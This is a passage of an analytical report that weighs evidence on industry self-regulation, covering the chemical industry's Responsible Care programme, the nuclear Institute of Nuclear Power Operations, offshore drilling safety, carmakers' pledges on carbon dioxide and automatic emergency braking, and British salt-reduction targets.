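One study found that plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Their pollution relative to plant size was 15.1% higher. Releases across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out almost four years of reductions. Possible reasons include regulators paying less attention to members, and managers treating membership as a substitute for investing in cleaner equipment.

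The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey has no effect of its own in Louisiana. That assumption would fail if Dow used what it learned at one plant to clean up another, but this would make members look cleaner than they should, so it can't explain why they looked dirtier. Using earlier association membership is more doubtful, because companies that joined in the 1980s may have had older plants that were harder to clean up.

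The exact size of the increase is also uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants and could not rule out any average effect between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Both versions suggest that the programme did little or nothing to reduce pollution, which is a safer conclusion than a 15.9% increase.

### Fewer accidents

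The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

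The study used the share of a company's toxic releases covered by compulsory air-pollution rules as an instrument for joining Responsible Care. A company that already had to cut those releases could join at little extra cost. The rules probably had no direct effect on accidents, because the equipment that removes chemicals from a plant's exhaust has little to do with guard rails or pressure checks.

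The 69.3% estimate still needs caution. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The 69.3% depends on the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the non-member rate. Members had larger plants in dirtier lines of business, so some excess is plausible, but a fourfold difference is hard to believe. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. When the economists instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, they estimated that the programme prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which would be a more believable reduction of roughly 30%. They found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

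### Why accidents and pollution might differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by what each improvement costs a company and what it gains. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one with closer attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign reports on safety and discuss them with their peers at regional meetings. Workers also had an obvious interest in following safer procedures. Cutting toxic releases often means rebuilding a production process or buying expensive equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies saved little by cutting them. On this account, the programme succeeded in reminding companies to act in their own interest but failed to make them spend money for other people's benefit.

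If that is right, non-members also had good reason to prevent accidents, and the safety gap should have closed. Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant safety advantage for members. Federal process safety rules, introduced in 1992, may have helped non-members catch up. The lack of a significant advantage fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the earlier estimate was wrong and members were never much safer.

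The explanation also implies that outside inspection should reduce pollution more than it reduces accidents, because companies have less reason of their own to cut pollution. A change in the association's rules made it possible to test this.

### Compulsory certification

By the late 1990s the association was under pressure from customers as well as critics. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need ISO 14001 certificates for their environmental management. Ford doubted that the association's voluntary reviews were good enough.

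In June 2002 the association decided to require independent certification, starting in 2005. Every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King says that the industry initially resisted his and Lenox's findings. He says it then responded constructively, with new leadership for the programme, outside checks and a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He cites a federal government report that credited their research with a direct role in the change.

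Later researchers tested the new rule by comparing how members' plants changed after 2005 with how other plants changed over the same period. This method controls for steady differences between the groups and trends they share. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) applied it to 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions.

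The cost explanation predicts the first result but not the second. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues cited early results suggesting that certification reduced pollution, and argued that outside checks help most where a voluntary programme is failing. The published pollution study does not support that argument.

Certification may have made little difference because certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, which need not lower its emissions. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, inspectors from the operators' own association judge how plants are run, and a government regulator can act on what they find. These studies may also have missed some of the effect if companies made changes before 2005. About half of the members had volunteered for a review by 2000, and companies knew from 2002 that certification was coming.

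King has become more positive about the programme. He reports that his later research with Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated, and he suggests that the reforms were responsible. But that research appeared in 2005, before the first round of compulsory certification was complete, so it can't show that certification worked.

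### What the programme did for share prices

King's other favourable finding is that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried about chemical production. The clearest evidence comes from Barnett and King, who found that after the programme began, the average accident's damage to the share prices of other companies in the same line of business shrank from about 1.1% to almost nothing. Time since Bhopal had no significant effect when they added it to their model to test whether fading memory of the disaster explained the change. The effects of the programme and of fading memory are still hard to separate completely, because the programme began only five years after Bhopal.

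The whole industry benefited from Responsible Care. An accident at a member's plant did less damage to other companies' shares than it would have done before, but members' shares were no better protected from accidents elsewhere than those of non-members. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) found the same pattern in ten years of data. Companies seemed to take part to keep up a programme that helped everyone, rather than for a reward reserved for members.

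Investors may have been responding to real improvements in safety, or simply to better public relations. Barnett and King favour the explanation that outsiders learned less that was new or alarming from an accident, because members had held thousands of plant tours, answered local officials' questions and helped one another respond to emergencies. King and Lenox had already noticed that self-regulation is harder when companies are protecting a reputation. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch have to protect the fish their income depends on, whereas chemical companies could repair their reputation without cutting pollution any faster than their competitors.

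## Nuclear power: the industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. American electricity companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has inspected and graded every commercial nuclear plant in the country since the 1980s. INPO has no legal power over its members, and only the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a plant or order it to shut down. Even so, INPO is probably the most admired case of industry self-regulation, and people who want a similar body for AI companies often cite it.

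### Why the utilities agreed to inspect one another

On 28 June 1979, four industry groups announced plans for an institute, according to *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, a memo by an NRC official (Mattson, 1979). In its *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, the industry promised industry-wide benchmarks and independent evaluations. The presidential commission investigating the accident did not report until that autumn, when it called for strict government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The institute, known as INPO, opened in December. The utilities had acted before anyone told them to, though they could see that tougher regulation was coming.

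Before the accident, nuclear utilities had kept to themselves. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), reports that officials remembered each one as an "island unto itself". He argues that the utilities united against a threat from within the industry, its unsafe operators. A disaster at one plant could turn voters and regulators against all of them, and a utility can't use a reactor for anything else, so even the owner of an excellent plant could lose it because of another utility's mistake.

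The danger also weakened the temptation to free-ride, because a utility that neglected safety risked its own plants as well as everyone else's. But a badly run company may not know that it is badly run. The utilities had also been poor at learning from one another. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island heard about it, and eighteen months later they made much the same mistake.

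### How the inspections work

The fullest public description of INPO's methods is in the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its January 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one visit. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site and then write their report. On site, they watch crews handle simulated emergencies and look at training, maintenance and how managers deal with problems. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes. It matches industry salaries so it can hire people who know as much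 as those they inspect. It has since added continuous monitoring of plant data, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview with an INPO executive.

INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. In 2010 about 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and most of the others had a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must immediately explain it to the others. At dinner afterwards INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. This gives the executives a reason to help the weakest plant, and they often lend it staff.

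The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. Its staff can see the grades, and it charges better plants lower premiums. It also requires its customers to be active members of INPO or to show that they have equally good oversight from elsewhere, an alternative no utility had ever tried.

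INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. A member that ignores a bad INPO report therefore risks attracting the attention of the NRC, which can stop it from operating.

INPO membership is fairly cheap. The 2010 budget of $99 million came to just under $1 million per reactor. Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so preventing one would cover a reactor's share for about ten years.

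### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

The Oil Spill Commission presents Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, as the case that established INPO's authority. It says that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant and that several executives later lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism. In its own account, INPO claims less credit for the shutdown.

That account is a twelve-page letter from Zack Pate, INPO's president, to a committee of the utility's directors on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC later that month. Pate wrote that INPO's inspectors had found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and had told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and rated the plant 5. Pate warned the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again because management had been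 defensive when it heard the results. INPO raised the plant's rating to 4 in October 1986.

A rating of 5 did not shut down Peach Bottom, although the Oil Spill Commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, fifteen months after the inspection that led to the 5. The order followed reports that operators were sleeping on shift, made by six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had told the utility's managers first, without result, and then went to the NRC. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the utility would run the plant safely. In the utility's interviews, witnesses described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and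 one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

INPO had correctly identified a management failure more than two years before the shutdown, but its inspectors had not discovered that operators were sleeping on duty. The inspectors arranged their visits in advance, so operators were unlikely to sleep in front of them.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it assembled an industry panel to advise on recovery. The utility then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel, and blamed the plant's operators more than its own headquarters. INPO gave the plant another 5 that autumn. When its team presented its findings from a visit to headquarters, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

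Pate took the matter to the directors. In his January letter, he pointed out that the utility had removed operators and the plant manager from their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the utility to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after the criticism became public, and the chairman and chief executive, James Everett, retired in April. These dates come from a chronology that the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert compiled largely from press reports. It puts the cost of the shutdown at $250 million to $300 million. The NRC proposed a fine of only $1.25 million and let the first reactor restart in April 1989. In a later assessment, the NRC said that the utility had produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

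For two years, INPO's private grades and letters had failed to change the utility's management. Its criticism had more influence after the NRC stopped the plant from earning money and after directors, co-owners and newspapers saw what Pate thought.

### The record since 1980

A common measure of how well a plant runs is its capacity factor, the electricity it generates in a year as a share of what it would generate at full power. The average for American reactors was 56.3% in 1980 and 58.0% in 1985, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in its *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). It was near 90% by the early 2000s (Gallier, *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*, 2022) and 91% in 2025 (EIA, *Nuclear explained U.S. nuclear industry*).

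Automatic shutdowns, which happen when a reactor's safety systems detect a possible problem, have become much rarer. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the Oil Spill Commission in 2010 that a typical reactor used to have about seven a year and now had none, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. He also said that workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Some reactors still had shutdowns, though. The NRC counted about 50 unplanned ones across roughly 104 reactors in 2007. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade website's tally, lists 464 automatic shutdowns between 2011 and the middle of 2026, which is about 30 a year, or one a year for every three reactors.

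These are large improvements in the plants' reliability, but reliability is only an indirect measure of safety. The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents are so rare that a long gap between them is weak evidence of greater safety.

### How much of the improvement is due to INPO?

Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemical companies. They have to rely on timing and on how well other explanations fit.

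The timing weakens the case that INPO improved plant performance. The average capacity factor was 55.9% in 1975 and only two points higher in 1985, more than five years after INPO was founded. However, the number of reactors grew from 71 in 1980 to 96 in 1985, and new plants often run badly at first. INPO also took time to gain authority, and the Peach Bottom case came only in 1987 and 1988.

Experience is a strong rival explanation, because the same growth in the fleet meant many operators were still learning in the 1980s. Energi Media's *The US operates the world’s largest nuclear power plant fleet*, which republishes a US government text, attributes higher capacity factors partly to experience and shorter refuelling stops.

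New owners can explain only the later part of the rise. Companies began buying reactors from utilities in the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. But Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reports that automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. By 1995 the median plant was available to produce 82.6% of its maximum output, a measure close to the capacity factor.

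The regulator changed at the same time as the industry. The NRC attributes safer plants partly to its own reforms, such as placing at least two resident inspectors at every site and requiring operators to report serious events immediately. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to the stricter rules that followed the accident and to anti-nuclear protesters, who learned enough engineering to identify each plant's faults.

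Some evidence suggests that INPO has helped. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, attributes the improvement since 1980 partly to INPO's initiatives. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". His praise carries somewhat less weight because he has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections.

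INPO very probably helped, but nobody has shown by how much. It also had an easier task than Responsible Care's pollution code, because much of what INPO taught its members made them money, while the code asked companies to spend money for other people's benefit. Raising a 1,000-megawatt reactor from 56% to 91% of capacity adds about 3 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about $120 million at $40 per megawatt-hour.

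### Davis-Besse and the argument about secrecy

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick to hold back the highly pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun losing its coolant.

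The corrosion had taken years, and rust-coloured deposits were visible on the lid in 2000, but INPO's regular evaluations did not catch it. The NRC missed it too, and had agreed to let the plant run until February 2002, several weeks past the deadline it had proposed for inspecting this kind of reactor for cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, later agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC. The plant stayed shut for two years.

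The usual indicators were poorly suited to finding this problem. A plant that puts off cleaning and inspecting its reactor lid spends more time generating electricity, so its capacity factor improves for a while. Inspectors who visit every two years also depend heavily on what a plant's staff tell them, as they had at Peach Bottom.

INPO shares its reports on a plant with that plant's managers and its grades with the utilities' chief executives, but it publishes neither. It removes a plant's name before sharing lessons from it with other plants. People who live near a reactor therefore can't find out whether INPO considers it badly run. The Oil Spill Commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour. The group has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the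 industry pays for it, which outsiders can't easily judge without seeing the reports.

INPO's defenders reply that people can speak candidly because the reports are secret. An engineer who expects a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer to read the report has good reason to tell inspectors as little as possible. Chief executives would also be less willing to hear their plants criticised in front of their peers if the reports were public.

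That is a good argument for keeping the inspectors' notes private, but a weaker one for hiding the grades. A restaurant inspector can publish a score without naming the cook who admitted to a mistake. But utilities would probably fight harder over a published grade, which might make INPO reluctant to give a 4 or a 5. At Peach Bottom, secrecy had not made the utility's senior managers candid. They at first refused to let INPO see the interviews about the sleeping operators. In September 1988, Pennsylvania's government ordered the utility and INPO to release files, but it gained access only through an agreement the following February.

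### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO's influence over its members depends on their having reactors to insure and a reputation to lose. Many companies now designing smaller reactors have neither. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Several of the nine said they might join later, and insurers may eventually push them to. An accident at a start-up could damage the whole industry, including utilities that have paid for INPO since 1979.

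### The copy for offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission that investigated it saw a problem like the one the utilities had faced in 1979, because one careless company could cause the whole oil industry to lose access to the Gulf. Its co-chair, William Reilly, said that an equivalent of INPO could work if the government backed it very strongly (Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010)).

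The commission had reason to insist on government backing. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked on offshore installations was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, wrote many of the safety standards that the US government adopted as regulations. It had also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every company to have a safety management system. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

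The commission therefore recommended a safety institute entirely separate from the lobbying group. Specialists from member companies would help audit other companies, which could be required to report their scores to their directors and insurers. The government could make membership a condition of drilling on federal property.

The commission also expected difficulties the utilities had not faced. Oil companies range from large multinationals to small exploration firms, and they work in changing locations with technology they prefer to keep from competitors. They also feared that cooperating on safety would expose them to antitrust claims.

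In 2011 the oil industry formed the Center for Offshore Safety (American Petroleum Institute, 2020), but the centre was part of the institute, a lobbying group, and membership was optional. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeated the call for an independent body with no advocacy role. It suggested separating the centre from the institute and requiring every organisation working offshore to join, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*. The centre's director replied that it had already put several of the recommended programmes in place, that non-members could use much of its work, and that "we'd love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

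Even without these features, the centre may have done some good. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits it with strengthening companies' safety management and spreading good practice, but says it has fallen short in gathering safety data. Later work by the National Academies found strong improvements offshore since 2010 and lists the centre among them, alongside a new federal safety agency, new rules on controlling wells and the compulsory safety management systems that the lobbying group had opposed. Because so much changed at once, the centre's effect is even harder to isolate than INPO's.

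## Cars: one pledge missed, one pledge kept

Carmakers have made two collective promises that, unlike the chemical industry's codes, set a numerical target and a deadline. In 1998 European manufacturers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, but they missed the target. In 2016 twenty companies promised American safety bodies that nearly all their new cars would have automatic emergency braking by the production year starting in September 2022, and all twenty reported meeting the commitment. A trade association made the European promise for all the manufacturers, while each company in the American agreement signed its own letter and reported its own figures every year.

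### The European promise on carbon dioxide

The European Union had wanted cars' average carbon dioxide emissions cut to 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. In March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) offered 140 grams by 2008. This was weaker than the EU's target but still 25% below the 1995 average of 186 grams, according to CORDIS's *Reduced carbon dioxide emissions from cars*, a notice from an EU information service. Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a campaign group's briefing, equates 140 grams with burning 6.0 litres of petrol or 5.3 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres.

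ACEA and the Commission reached agreement that July. ACEA's board adopted the commitment, the Commission issued a recommendation recognising it, and the two exchanged letters about how it would work. The European Commission (1998) approved of the "clearly quantified" objective. ACEA also promised to put models emitting 120 grams or less on the market by 2000, according to IDAE, Spain's energy agency. Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations made the same 140-gram promise a year later, with a deadline of 2009.

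The Commission reported the average emissions of new cars under a monitoring scheme that the EU set up in 2000. The European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010) gives the 2008 average as 153.5 grams, so the industry had cut 32.5 of the 46 grams it promised, or about 71%. Emissions had fallen by roughly 1.5% a year since 1995, but meeting the target required 2.2% a year.

That average includes Japanese and Korean cars, whose makers had another year to meet their target, but those cars can't explain the gap. If they made up a fifth of sales, they would have had to emit more than 200 grams on average for European cars to have reached 140. The Commission had also stopped applying a 0.7% correction for a change in the test procedure, but the correction would change the result by only about a gram.

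The pledge was not responsible for all of the 32.5-gram reduction. The EU's strategy also included better information for buyers and tax measures to promote efficient cars, according to the Council of the European Union (2008). Researchers would need to separate the pledge's effect from those of the other two measures and fuel prices to say how much it contributed.

### Why nobody was answerable

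ACEA sold no cars itself, and it had promised an average for the whole industry without assigning each company a share of the cuts. If ten companies of equal size all started at 186 grams, and nine cut their emissions to the 140-gram target while the tenth did nothing, the average would be 144.6. The tenth company would avoid the cost of redesigning its cars, and the industry would miss its target by less than 5 grams. Makers of large cars and makers of small cars could also each argue that the other should improve first, and the agreement had no rule for settling this.

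In Dawson and Segerson's model, some companies meet a collective target even while others free-ride, because a tax of known size will follow if the target is missed. European carmakers faced a vaguer threat, a law that the EU had yet to write. Monitoring did not solve the problem either. Transport & Environment warned before the deadline that the commitment was not on track, but nobody could tell from an industry average which companies were to blame.

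In 2009 the EU replaced the promise with a binding regulation that gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of the cars it sold. A manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay for every excess gram on every car, so it no longer gained by doing nothing while others cut their emissions.

### The American promise on emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, challenged carmakers to make it standard. NHTSA issued the challenge jointly with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers fund. Ten companies agreed at once. By March 2016 twenty had agreed, and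 together they accounted for more than 99% of new cars sold in the United States.

Under the terms in IIHS (2016), the companies would fit the system to virtually all cars and light trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds by the production year that began on 1 September 2022, and to trucks of up to 10,000 pounds three years later. IIHS later counted a company as having met the first deadline if it reached 95%. Cars with manual gearboxes had until 2024. A system qualified if it took at least 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph in both. Each company's letter and yearly reports went on a public government website, and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, helped monitor progress.

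The table gives the share of light vehicles with a qualifying system at eight of the twenty companies, for production years ending in August.

| Company | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | 97% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Honda | 30% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| General Motors | 20% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6% | 14% | 96% | 96% |
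| Ford | 2% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Porsche | 0% | 55% | 70% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 75% | 99% |

The first column comes from NHTSA and the others from IIHS, but the companies supplied all the figures and attested that their own systems passed the tests. Some figures are out of date because a company could stop reporting once it reached 95%. Jaguar Land Rover's zero in 2020 means it had not reported that its systems met the standard. Consumer Reports found some form of automatic braking on all its 2021 models.

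The pledge had no interim targets, and several companies left most of the work until late. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) listed ten companies that had already met the pledge and five that had equipped fewer than half their vehicles. In the same announcement, a Consumer Reports executive said the laggards, "especially Fiat Chrysler", must explain how they would catch up. Fiat Chrysler's share of vehicles equipped rose from 14% to 43% the next year and to 96% the year after. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reported that fifteen companies had met the pledge by late 2022. The last five did so in the final year.

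Progress on heavier trucks was patchier. In 2016 the companies promised to equip virtually all vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds with autobrake. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) describes the test for the 2025 deadline as 95% of a company's total production, light and heavy vehicles combined. General Motors already passed that test in 2023, even though it had equipped only 6% of its heavier vehicles.

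### Why the companies kept this one

The public could see which companies had fallen behind. If Ford had stayed at 2%, anyone could have compared that figure with Toyota's 56%. The number, the deadline and the name of the responsible company were all public, whereas the European agreement had not named the company responsible.

The promise was also easier to keep. Carmakers could add sensors and software without changing the kind of cars they sold, and by 2020 the system was standard on affordable models as well as luxury ones. Cutting emissions often means making cars lighter or less powerful, which many buyers don't want even though it would save them fuel.

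Buyers could also see which cars had the technology. NHTSA had decided in November 2015 to list automatic braking among the recommended features in its safety ratings, starting with 2018 models. Consumer Reports gave cars extra points for braking systems that detected pedestrians or worked at highway speeds, and IIHS made pedestrian detection part of the criteria for its safety awards. These ratings rewarded companies that went beyond the pledge, and by 2022 most companies fitted systems that earned a higher IIHS grade than the pledge required.

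The ratings make it hard to say how much the pledge itself achieved. Nearly every carmaker signed, so researchers have no comparison group, and some companies were moving fast anyway. In 2016 IIHS forecast that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and it later raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. The first forecast relies on NHTSA's estimate that a law would have taken three years longer, so it credits the pledge with every car that would have had the system by then even without a pledge or a law.

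### Was the promise too weak?

In January 2016 Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to require automatic braking on all light vehicles. They argued that the industry's voluntary commitment was unenforceable, set looser tests than NHTSA's own ratings, and left out a related technology that adds force when a driver brakes too gently. Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* reports that the agency missed its 120-day deadline to reply and the groups sued.

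Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, called the deal "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive" on the day NHTSA announced it. In the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal a Safety* (2016), he said that hitting a parked car at 12 mph was like hitting a barrier at 6 mph, which kills nobody. Companies could sell automatic braking as an expensive option until 2022, and the government could not order a recall if they broke the agreement, though it could have done so under a safety standard. He hoped the next transport secretary would follow Brock Adams, who had cancelled a predecessor's voluntary agreement with carmakers on passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything.

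Ditlow was wrong to say that the agreement would at best reduce property damage. IIHS research found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking had half as many rear-end crashes as cars without them, and such crashes injure people. His point about deaths was stronger, because the pledge did not cover pedestrians. In 2022, IIHS reported that most pedestrian detection systems worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

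NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017. In the Federal Register (2017), it argued that a safety standard often takes six to ten years to reach all new vehicles, and that fixing detailed requirements too early could hold back a fast-changing technology. It expected the pledge and the ratings together to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a law, and said it could still write a rule later if needed.

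NHTSA's own estimate implies that a standard begun in 2016 would have taken full effect between 2022 and 2026. The pledge therefore probably brought basic automatic braking to most cars sooner than a law would have, but it may have delayed better braking by several years. Whether it did depends on how demanding a standard the agency would have written in 2016, when the technology was less mature, which nobody can know.

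### The 2024 rule and the industry's challenge

In November 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set a standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in spring 2024. By September 2029, nearly all new cars and trucks of up to 10,000 pounds would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and night, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The brakes would also have to engage at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle was imminent. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

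The new standard is far harder to meet than the pledge, which a car could satisfy by slowing from 25 to 15 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so stopping from 62 mph removes almost ten times as much energy.

The carmakers' main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. The agency made limited changes in November 2024, which the Alliance's president called "disastrous". In January 2025 the group asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule, saying it was "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). The group cited the voluntary commitment in the background section of its press release on the lawsuit, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed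 Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the new administration's request, and it was still on hold in spring 2026.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give large manufacturers until September 2031, and small ones until 2032, to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reported that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had difficulty avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and the industry had more than five years to prepare.

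A system that passes a 25 mph test may fail at 62 mph or at night, so the 90% figure does not show that carmakers could meet the rule on time. The test results partly support the industry's complaint, but they come from cars built four years before the deadline, and a company that expects the deadline to move has less reason to improve its cars. The 2029 date remains law until NHTSA finalizes the change, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

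## Food in Britain: reformulation pledges compared with a tax

Since 2003 British governments have tried several ways of getting companies to put less salt and sugar in food and drink. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), a regulator independent of ministers, set voluntary salt targets and checked progress closely. In 2011 ministers loosened this system and let companies choose their own pledges under the Public Health Responsibility Deal. From 2016 the government asked food companies to cut sugar voluntarily, while preparing a tax on sugary drinks. This comes close to an experiment because largely the same industry faced every scheme, but the schemes ran at different times and covered different products.

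### Salt targets that a regulator checked

Salt raises blood pressure, which increases the risk of heart disease and stroke, and most of the salt people eat in rich countries comes from processed food. In 1994 an expert committee recommended that adults eat no more than 6 grams a day on average, but the Department of Health rejected the advice two years later. The salt industry had paid for years of publicity disputing the evidence against salt, according to *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?*, a comparison of British and South African policy. This publicity included a supposedly independent "Salt Data Centre", much like the tobacco companies' research committee.

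The FSA adopted salt reduction as a policy in 2003, aiming to cut average intake from 9.5 g a day to 6 g by 2010. In 2006 it published targets for 85 categories of food. MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues (2015), in *Food and the responsibility deal*, explain that companies had four years to cut the salt in each category by roughly 10% to 20%. The FSA would review progress after two years and set a further cut, repeating the process until intake reached 6 g.

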